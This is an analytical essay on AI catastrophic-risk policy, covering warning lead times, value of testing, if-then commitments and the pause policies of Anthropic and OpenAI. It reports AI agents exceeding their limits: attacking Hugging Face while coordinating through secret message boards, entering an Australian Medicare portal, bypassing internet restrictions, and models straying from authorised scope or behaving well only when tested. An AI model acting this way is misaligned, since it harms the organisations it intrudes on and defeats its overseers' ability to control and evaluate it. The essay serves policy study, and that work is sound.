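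Bengio and colleagues write that managing a possible loss of control could require substantial preparation, although its likelihood, nature and timing remain unusually unclear.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. People who think that operators will always be able to switch AI systems off deny that there is a point of no return, and people who expect a series of small accidents first deny that persuasive evidence will come late. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. A government that otherwise expected warnings to come in time would then value the 80% test at about 3.1 units instead of 4.6, a reduction of about a third. Only someone nearly certain of all four premises should regard the test as useless.

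### How long it takes to learn and respond

David Kelly and Charles Kolstad's "Bayesian Learning, Growth, and Pollution" (1999) models a planner who learns how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet by observing the climate. In the model, learning usually took more than 90 years because temperatures vary so much from year to year. Cutting emissions slowed learning further because it weakened the signal.

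The European Union's AI Act shows how long a legal response can take. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) records that the European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal, not counting the time spent preparing it. This timeline is a poor guide to how quickly governments act in an emergency, because lawmakers were writing general rules for a whole market and had no crisis to hurry them. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, many governments closed their borders within weeks.

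AI agents have changed much faster. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks they can carry out on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, in "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), put the recent doubling time at a little over four months, for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Suppose that a clear warning sign appears three doublings before systems become dangerous. People would have 21 months to respond if each doubling takes seven months, but 12 if it takes four. A response that takes 18 months would be finished in time only at the slower pace.

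For a response as slow as the AI Act, the sign would have to appear nine doublings in task length ahead at the slower pace, when agents could handle tasks only about one five-hundredth as long as the dangerous ones, and about 16 doublings ahead at the faster pace. Task length is only a rough stand-in for danger, but it is hard to imagine a convincing warning from systems so much weaker than the dangerous ones.

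New abilities in AI models may appear suddenly, with no gradual approach to observe. Kolt and colleagues compare this to water freezing at a certain temperature. Their most striking example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would remain too hard for AI for at least several years, and earlier models solved 2% of them. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25%. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, later measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released, a smaller jump.

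Some jumps may also come from how researchers score models. In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look sudden. If a model gets credit for a sum only when every digit is right, its score can stay near zero while its errors shrink, then jump. Giving partial credit would show the improvement earlier, which might provide part of the missing warning.

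The race between capabilities and defences is easiest to see in hacking. Bengio told Transformer that AI models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. He cited the use of Anthropic's Claude Code in attacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Those attacks were survivable, and defenders could learn from them.

### Harm that follows its trigger

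Some disasters begin long before anyone can see them. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which it is bound to melt, or it may not pass it for decades. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a planner who controls a quantity such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people with a disease. If the quantity rises above an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. The planner sees only the arrival, so in this model experience can never give a useful warning.

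Earlier economic models avoided the difficulty by assumption. In some, a catastrophe is certain to come eventually, and people can only postpone or soften it. In others, it strikes as soon as society crosses the threshold, so if it hasn't happened yet, every past step was safe. Liski and Salanié allow for uncertainty about whether earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, and they call the probability that this has happened the "legacy of the past".

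The legacy depends on when society took its risks as well as how large they were. Suppose a country deploys AI in two steps. Each has a 5% chance of triggering a catastrophe, which then arrives at a constant rate, after ten years on average. If the country takes both steps today, the legacy is about 10%. If it took one step 20 years ago and takes the other today, and nothing has gone wrong so far, the legacy is about 6%, because a catastrophe from the earlier step would probably have arrived by now. A fast rollout therefore leaves more undetected danger than a slow one of the same size.

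How the planner should respond to a high legacy depends on whether holding back now would reduce the damage from a catastrophe already on its way. If it would, the best policy is to cut back sharply at first. As time passes without a catastrophe, the planner becomes more optimistic and can return to the earlier level or exceed it. If holding back would do little to reduce the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious, because it is better to enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

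Both cases could occur with AI. If many hospitals and power grids run on an AI system with a hidden flaw, moving some of them to other systems would limit the damage, so suspecting a flaw is a reason for caution. Human extinction belongs to the fatalistic case because it would be equally complete however widely people had used AI beforehand. But in the model, nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has been triggered. If an AI system had copied itself outside its developer's control, people might still find it and shut it down, so a government that suspected this would have reason to search for the copy rather than give up.

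### Nobody observes an extinction afterwards

People who survive an ordinary disaster can count how often such disasters happen and prepare for the next one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that counting past events underestimates the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and other events that could kill everyone, because no one survives the worst ones to count them.

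In one of their examples, there is a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given period and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on all 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their records. People who took 9% as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and that factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero.

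Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this reasoning neglects a base rate, using a similar model of supervolcanoes. Suppose, for example, that people on one planet think the chance of an eruption is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, and they find no eruption in their records. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have a clean record if the chance is 50%, and 950 do if it is 5%. The probability that the chance is 50% therefore falls from one half to 500 ÷ 1,450, or 34%.

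Looking only at the planets with people on them still gives a probability of 34%, the same as the ordinary calculation at the start, if we also count as evidence that such planets are rarer when eruptions are likely (550 against 955). Someone who worried about the missing planets might leave this out and consider only how many of the planets with people have a clean record. A clean record is nearly as common among them under the high chance (500 of 550) as under the low one (950 of 955), so it seems to show very little, and the probability falls only to 48%.

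Thomas's objection seems right if people may treat their own existence as evidence like any other, although philosophers disagree about when that is allowed. The dispute matters less for AI than for volcanoes, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes or near misses to correct. Whichever side is right, nobody could learn from human extinction after it happened, so every usable warning has to come from smaller events, tests or theory.

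### How a high standard of proof causes delay

Tests before release are supposed to give the earliest warning, but some models behave differently when people test them, so the evidence from tests is likely to stay ambiguous. The time needed to gather as much evidence as decision-makers demand then becomes part of the lead time.

Suppose the government with the 10% estimate refuses to buy the safeguard until it is 90% sure of the danger, although its action threshold is 20%. One positive result from the 80% test raises its estimate to 47%. If the tests' errors are independent, a second raises it to 88% and a third to 98%. If each test takes six months, the government acts after 18 months instead of six. It also misses more real dangers, because only about half of them would produce three positive results in a row.

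Casper and colleagues warn that demands for more evidence often serve those who gain from delay. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer the year before. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern in industry campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and that those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Even with a 10% chance of disaster on every launch, a shuttle would succeed nine times in a row 39% of the time.

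These cases show that a high standard of proof can do harm, but not how often it does, because Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also count the false alarms and the money that a high standard of proof saved.

It is also reasonable to want evidence before acting. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models, he said that rules for AI must rest on empirical evidence. "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, asks for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The action threshold partly supports this position because it is higher for expensive measures, but it is very low for cheap ones. If a measure cost 1 unit and prevented the loss of 100, its threshold would be 1%, and the government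 whose estimate is 10% should adopt it without any test.

Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that weak scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to hurry with process rules, such as requirements to register powerful models with the government or report incidents, because these rules are usually cheap and produce the missing evidence. This argument is strongest for rules that cost little to follow, and some of the process rules they list, such as independent risk assessments, could cost a developer much more than registering a model.

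Druzin and colleagues argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, states should not put off preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning remains in dispute. It also gives little help in choosing a measure, since restrictions on AI can have irreversible consequences too.

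### The case for gradual warning

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time to react to AI. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method has to become a product, and people and organisations then have to rebuild their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

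On this view, AI's power grows only as fast as people hand it responsibility. They hand it over most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm, because regulators, insurers and customers want proof of reliability first. A system that misunderstood its instructions in dangerous ways would fail at minor tasks long before anyone let it run something vital. Operators can also monitor an AI system, restrict its permissions and build in automatic cut-offs, so safety does not depend on giving it perfect goals. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments strengthen society's ability to absorb shocks and work to reduce uncertainty. They think drastic measures against speculative dangers could leave society more fragile.

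Much of the history of technology supports them. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and airlines then changed their practices. The documented harms of AI are following the same course, with banks learning something about the next kind of fraud from each new one.

Whether small accidents give enough notice of a large one depends on how quickly the large one follows. Suppose that a catastrophe is on its way and that survivable incidents happen once a year on average, with both arriving at constant rates. The probability that the first incident comes at least one lead time before the catastrophe is:

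[a ÷ (a + c)] × e^(−cL)

Here a is the yearly rate of incidents, c is the yearly rate of catastrophe and L is the lead time in years.

| Average wait for the catastrophe | Chance that an incident comes first | With a lead time of three months | With a lead time of one year | With a lead time as long as the AI Act's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 98% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| 10 years | 91% | 89% | 82% | 54% |
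| 2 years | 67% | 59% | 40% | 5% |

People who expect change to take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can reasonably assume the top row applies, where even a slow legislature usually has time to respond. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years are closer to the bottom row, where a response has to be ready almost at once. The two sides could agree that incidents will come first and still disagree about whether to wait for them.

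The calculation also assumes that people recognise the first incident as a warning and learn from it. That did not happen in February 2023, when Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on its cause. Quick repairs like this protect users, but they can also remove the visible symptoms and leave the cause in place.

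### What the incidents of 2026 showed

The attack on Hugging Face is the best example so far of a survivable step. According to the "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report", which OpenAI published in August 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after it began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training. This fits the gradual view, in which people notice a failure, survive it and change what they do.

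An earlier incident took far longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prompt notice would have given Australian officials three weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents could stray into other organisations' systems. The government learned of the intrusion on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened and about two months after the larger attack was over.

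Neither incident shows that an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues expect that a severe loss of control would require a system to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans in complex environments and defeat other people's attempts to regain control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some of the first ability by using secret message boards. They also coordinated, though over days rather than months. But they were pursuing a testing goal, so the attack gave little information about what would happen if agents resisted people's efforts to stop them. The ability to defeat those efforts would create a point of no return, and a survivable incident is unlikely to demonstrate it fully, because people would have to lose control for a while to find out.

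The attack also came from agents in a test, before any customer had given them work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies mostly on organisations being slow to hand AI responsibility, and that slowness gives less protection when the danger arises inside the developer's own computers. Their advice to restrict permissions and monitor systems still applies, and the attack is a reason to follow it more strictly.

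The incidents are weaker evidence for gradual warnings than they seem, because people who think the danger will emerge in small steps and many who think the last step will be sudden both expected events like these. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now if the gradual view is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the gradual view should then move only to 60%.

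The 12 weeks in the Medicare case are firmer evidence about lead time, because they measure part of it directly. If agents' abilities double every four months, more than half a doubling would happen during a delay of that length, before the government had begun to consider its response. A duty to report incidents promptly could remove much of that delay. When Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025, only the EU had enacted such a duty for developers of the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues say that several jurisdictions have since developed reporting frameworks, which are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be. Faster reporting would not shorten the time governments need to agree on a response.

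## Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action

Lead time includes the months people spend deciding how to respond to a warning, and they can do much of that before any warning arrives. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign of danger appears. Suppose it takes three months to recognise a warning, nine to decide what to do and six to do it, for a total of 18 months. If people decide beforehand, the response takes nine months. In the earlier example with abilities doubling every four months, people had 12 months after a clear sign, which is enough time only if they have already decided what to do.

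Karnofsky (2024) gives the fullest account of the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a company whose policy the paper discusses.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The sign of danger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model whose advice would give an attacker a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He has in mind an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The detail matters because with a vaguer tripwire, such as "dangerous AI", people would still have to argue later about whether it had been crossed.

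The ideal test would give such people the model, give a control group only textbooks and search engines, and compare how many succeeded. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so researchers approximate it. They can ask volunteers to work with a harmless substitute, or to consult a human expert playing a future AI, which shows where advice helps most. Most tests are much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the whole process, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Testers also have to work hard to bring out a model's best performance, because better prompts or tools can reveal abilities that a quick test misses.

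The commitment also needs a margin so that it applies before a model has the dangerous ability. The longer the protective measure takes to put in place, the wider the margin has to be. If the warning sign is the length of tasks models can complete, and that length doubles every four months, a measure that takes eight months has to start when models reach a quarter of the dangerous length. A wider margin gives people more time but also applies the commitment to more harmless models.

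In Karnofsky's example, once a model reaches the tripwire, the company may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. If the company can't do both, it may not release the model or even keep it. In practice, the company would probably have to pause development when it saw warning signs that the tripwire was near.

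Finally, someone has to check that companies keep their commitments. Karnofsky mentioned company boards and outside auditors, but he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He thought regulators might be able to write proven commitments into law after about two years.

He hopes that the approach will appeal both to people who expect the danger soon and to people who doubt that it will ever come, since the doubters expect the approach to require little more than tests. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* points out that scholars who want policy to rest on evidence have asked for a similar blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses.

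Agreement may be harder than this suggests, because people with different priors need different amounts of evidence. If everyone accepts an action threshold of 20%, someone with a prior of 10% would act after one positive result from the 80% test. Someone with a prior of 1% would need a second, independent positive result, which would raise the probability to 39%. Evidence strong enough to persuade both to act will usually come later.

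### Preparations that help whatever the evidence shows

An if-then commitment shortens the time needed to decide by tying a particular response to a particular warning sign. Other preparations shorten the time needed to recognise a warning and carry out a response, and they are useful in many futures. Inspectors hired now can examine whatever models companies build, and a duty to report incidents can reveal dangers that nobody thought to write into a rule.

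In *Radical Optionality* (20 April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue for this kind of preparation. They assume that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what the AI systems involved will be able to do. They also assume that governments will inevitably have to oversee these systems to some degree, and that building the institutions to do so takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later.

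Their proposals include reporting duties for developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against the theft of model weights, and a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They also favour if-then rules, which are less likely to restrict companies unnecessarily because they apply only when a stated condition occurs.

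Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. A government that could order a company to shut down a dangerous system could respond quickly to a loss of control, but it could also use that power against its opponents. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War misused emergency and national security powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Emergency powers therefore belong in a different group from inspectors and reporting duties, although all of them are ways to prepare for many possible futures.

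The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on these preparations. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of some benefit would still repay its cost many times over. Like the earlier examples with tiny probabilities, this argument depends on the assumed size of the stakes. It also doesn't help a government choose between measures, because almost any measure would pass. The case for cheap preparation is stronger, since in the earlier hedging example it was the best policy for people with very different estimates of the danger.

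Winter and Bullock also show how a trigger can go out of date. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the world's best systems. Legislators would have needed a new law to change the figure, so Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update such definitions, although this would also make them easier to weaken.

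### Why an early promise is hard to keep

A company's promise to pause is likely to come due when pausing is expensive, because the model that shows the warning sign will probably be its most valuable and rivals may be close behind. Suppose a pause would have cost the company 5 units when it made the promise, but costs 40 by the time the 80% test comes out positive. The probability of danger is now 47%. A catastrophe would cost society 100 units, of which the company counts only 30 as its own loss. Pausing therefore saves society an expected 47 units but saves the company only 14, which is less than the 40 it would lose by pausing. The company will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost at least another 26 units in fines, lost customers or departing staff.

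Rivals can remove even society's reason for the pause. If another company would release an equally dangerous system anyway with probability r, the pause saves society only 47 × (1 − r). At a cost of 40, the pause is worthwhile only while r is below 15%, but at the original cost of 5, it is worthwhile until r reaches 89%.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) study this problem in a model of a risky technology, where total past use may cross a hidden tipping point after which an irreversible catastrophe becomes more likely. If people can tell when they have crossed it, they keep to their original plan, and a binding cap on use only does harm. If they can't tell, Martimort and Guillouet argue, a planner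 would like to promise low use in the future but will choose higher use when the time comes. A cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, such as the four-year ban on genetically modified crops that Switzerland voted for in 2017, can then help, but it can't respond to what people learn while it lasts.

A single planner who remembers the past and updates by Bayes' rule should not have this problem. Getting through a year without a catastrophe multiplies the expected value of every remaining plan by the same factor, so the best plan stays the best. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) reaches a compatible result with a later model. If later decision-makers can see what earlier ones did, they can follow the best plan without a cap. If they can't, they are too cautious, though the paper describes the resulting loss as minor. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*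 (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) instead justifies caps on early use by assuming that the people in authority have biased beliefs.

The last explanation fits AI best. The people who have to keep a promise about AI may not be the people who wanted it. Managers change, companies bear only part of the harm they risk, and a developer may be too confident about its own safeguards. A rule that binds these decision-makers can be worth having even if an ideal planner would not need it.

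### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such commitment from an AI company in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and specified the safeguards a model would need if it crossed them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's pledge that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

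Part of the policy worked. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the theft of its models and their misuse to make chemical or biological weapons. In announcing a new version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it adds the safeguards as a precaution when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. It was able to introduce the May 2025 protections on its own and at a reasonable cost.

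The warning sign did less to settle arguments about risk. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped to use the thresholds to persuade governments and other developers to act, but its own uncertainty weakened that case.

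Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards do not yet match theirs. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

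Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The calculation above partly supports this, because one company's expensive pause does little good when a rival is likely to release an equally dangerous system. But the new conditions are hard to meet, because a single secretive competitor could leave Anthropic without enough evidence that either one is met.

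In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger burdensome safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but decided that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not follow.

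They also acknowledge that the change gave up a credible signal, because a real pause would have shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A public report that admits the risk is high while defending the release would not have the same effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky himself led the work on version 3.0.

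### OpenAI's threshold and its pauses

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under the version that Karnofsky quoted in 2024, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "high" or lower (the top score was "critical"), and could release it only if the score was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Models at the High level need them before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and committed to halting further development at that level until it had.

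On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra" that the company had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical level in "Path to Astra" (September 2026). It announced this on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Axios's "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

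OpenAI had decided beforehand what evidence would trigger action, and it acted while it was still unsure, which is the purpose of a safety margin. It had been much less definite about what the action would be. Under the older version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could have released a Critical model only if it judged that safeguards had brought the risk score down to medium. Under the 2025 version, it had to judge that the safeguards were sufficient, but it had put off deciding what they would be.

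The pauses in training mostly look like decisions made at the time. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These measures followed the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was also strengthening the controls on Astra, so the rule for Critical models may have played a part. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026), an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. In both accounts the trigger was an incident, whereas the thresholds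 in the 2025 framework are levels of ability. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves that decision to OpenAI.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026), said the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The 2025 framework has no threshold for such behaviour, so OpenAI probably made this decision on the spot too.

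Anthropic also paused some work without a pledge that required it. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses came after something had gone wrong, and outsiders could not have known in advance what would cause a pause or how long it would last.

### Whether an imperfect trigger is worth having

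A trigger fails if a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well, because the company then sees no sign of danger and is not committed to act. A company can instead act unless tests rule out the danger, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This rule resembles the earlier test that detects 95% of real dangers but gives false alarms half the time. When the government put the chance of danger at 10% and the safeguard cost 20 units, that test was worth nothing. If the safeguard cost 5, the test would be worth about 1.8. The rule therefore suits low-cost measures better than long pauses.

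Companies can also change which evidence triggers action as their models get close to producing it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical rule written in 2020 under which developers would pause if AI appeared to behave deceptively. Models have since done this or come close, and no developer paused because of it, so the post proposes that companies now act as though they had made the commitment.

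People may have good reasons for changing a rule, however. Anthropic's original policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify them. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company made such a change because it learned something or because the old rule was inconvenient. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May 2026.

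The best reply to these objections is that even an unreliable promise can save time. The government's 80% test was worth 1.4 units when half of true warnings came too late. Suppose that an if-then commitment, if the government keeps it, cuts the share of late warnings to a quarter. If the government breaks it, half of them come late as before, or three quarters if officials relied on the promise and prepared nothing else:

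| Chance that the government keeps its promise | Value of the test if officials prepare anyway | Value of the test if they rely on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

If officials keep preparing after the government promises to act on a test's result, the promise makes the test more valuable as long as there is some chance the government will keep it. If they rely on the promise instead of preparing, it helps only when the government is more likely than not to keep it. A company's published threshold could do similar harm if it persuaded legislators that they didn't need to act.

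The table leaves out the risk that a false alarm triggers the promised measure. More than half of the government's positive results are wrong, so an expensive measure should end after a fixed period unless new evidence supports it. Someone other than the company should also have to approve any change to the warning sign or the measure. A regulator could do this only if it had testers able to judge the company's reasons, and Winter and Bullock report that both the US government and the European Union are struggling to hire them.

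## When research beats acting on documented harms or on the tail

A government or foundation that pays for testers, inspectors and studies has less to spend on people whom AI is already harming or on a safeguard against catastrophe. It should keep funding research until the next dollar would do more good spent on one of those, counting the harm that happens while the research runs.

### A budget of 100

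Suppose a foundation has 100 units of money. Each unit spent on documented harms prevents 1.5 units of harm, so the whole budget prevents 150. Spending the whole budget on a safeguard against the tail risk prevents 1,000 units if the danger is real and nothing otherwise. With a prior of 10% that the danger is real, the safeguard prevents 100 units in expectation, so documented harms are the better use of the money.

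Now suppose that research costing 10 would settle whether the danger is real before the foundation spends the other 90. If the danger is real, the foundation buys the safeguard and prevents 900. If not, it spends the 90 on documented harms and prevents 135:

expected yield with research = 0.10 × 900 + 0.90 × 135 = 211.5

In nine cases out of ten, the research only confirms the foundation's first choice, and the foundation prevents 15 fewer units of harm than it would have without the research. In the tenth case, the research redirects the money, and the foundation prevents 750 more. This is the same value-of-information calculation as before, except that the foundation pays for the research out of the budget it is allocating.

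Waiting for the answer has a cost too. Suppose the delay costs a tenth of the benefit of work on documented harms, and the safeguard loses a share f of its benefit because it starts late:

expected yield with research and delay = 0.10 × 900 × (1 − f) + 0.90 × 135 × 0.9 = 199.35 − 90f

This falls to 150 when f is about 55%. The last column of the table gives the same limit for other priors:

| Prior | Best use without research | Expected yield without research | Expected yield with research, no delay costs | Share of the safeguard's benefit that delay can destroy before research stops paying |
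|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Documented harms | 150 | 143 | Research does not pay |
| 3% | Documented harms | 150 | 158 | Research does not pay |
| 5% | Documented harms | 150 | 173 | 23% |
| 10% | Documented harms | 150 | 211.5 | 55% |
| 15% | Either | 150 | 250 | 65% |
| 30% | Safeguard | 300 | 364.5 | 20% |
| 50% | Safeguard | 500 | 517.5 | 2% |
| 60% | Safeguard | 600 | 594 | Research does not pay |

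If waiting causes no loss, research is worth funding for anyone whose prior is between about 2% and 57%. These limits depend on the cost of the research. If it cost 1 unit instead of 10, the lower limit would fall to about 0.2%.

Real research seldom settles a question for certain. If the 10 units bought the earlier test with 80% detection and 10% false alarms, the expected yield would be 184 instead of 211.5. Returns to research also diminish. Suppose the first 5 units give a 60% chance of settling the question, the next 5 raise it to 85% and another 5 raise it to 95%. If the question stays open, the foundation spends what is left on documented harms. Its expected yield is 191 after the first 5 units, 200 after 10 and 196 after 15. The foundation should stop at 10, because the last 5 units add only 7 to the expected yield by making an answer more likely, and spending them directly would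 have prevented 11 units of harm.

### Which use wins

Firm evidence about a harm lowers the value of studying it further. If the foundation doesn't know whether a unit spent on documented harms prevents 1.2 or 1.8 units, finding out won't change its decision, because either figure is better than the 1.0 it expects from the safeguard. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, Science, 2025) lists scams, non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable systems, bias and privacy violations among the risks that already cause harm. For these, the funder usually has to decide which remedy to fund. Firm evidence that a harm exists doesn't show that a particular programme reduces it, so a cheap comparison of two anti-fraud programmes can still be worth funding.

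The same article finds only partial evidence for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Experts disagree widely about these risks, and Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a reason for policymakers to speed up the production of evidence. But disagreement alone doesn't justify research on the tail, which is worthwhile when an answer could come soon and somebody would move money because of it. Studies of AI hacking come close to meeting both conditions, since testers can measure a new model's abilities within weeks and banks can act on the result. Studies of loss of control meet them less well, because the most informative evidence may come late.

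Acting on the tail immediately is best for a funder whose prior is already above the threshold and who expects delay to significantly reduce the safeguard's benefit. A foundation with a 30% prior would get 364.5 from doing research first if delay did not reduce that benefit, against 300 from buying the safeguard now. If delay destroys a fifth of the benefit, the foundation does better to buy now. For a foundation with a 50% prior, even a small loss from delay makes buying now the better choice.

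### Probabilities that nobody can check

All of this assumes that the foundation has a prior worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments do not have one. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is a record of similar events, which insurers use, but nothing resembles extinction by AI. The second is a theory, which physicists can use for asteroids, but nobody has a theory of technological progress and governance that would give a number. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

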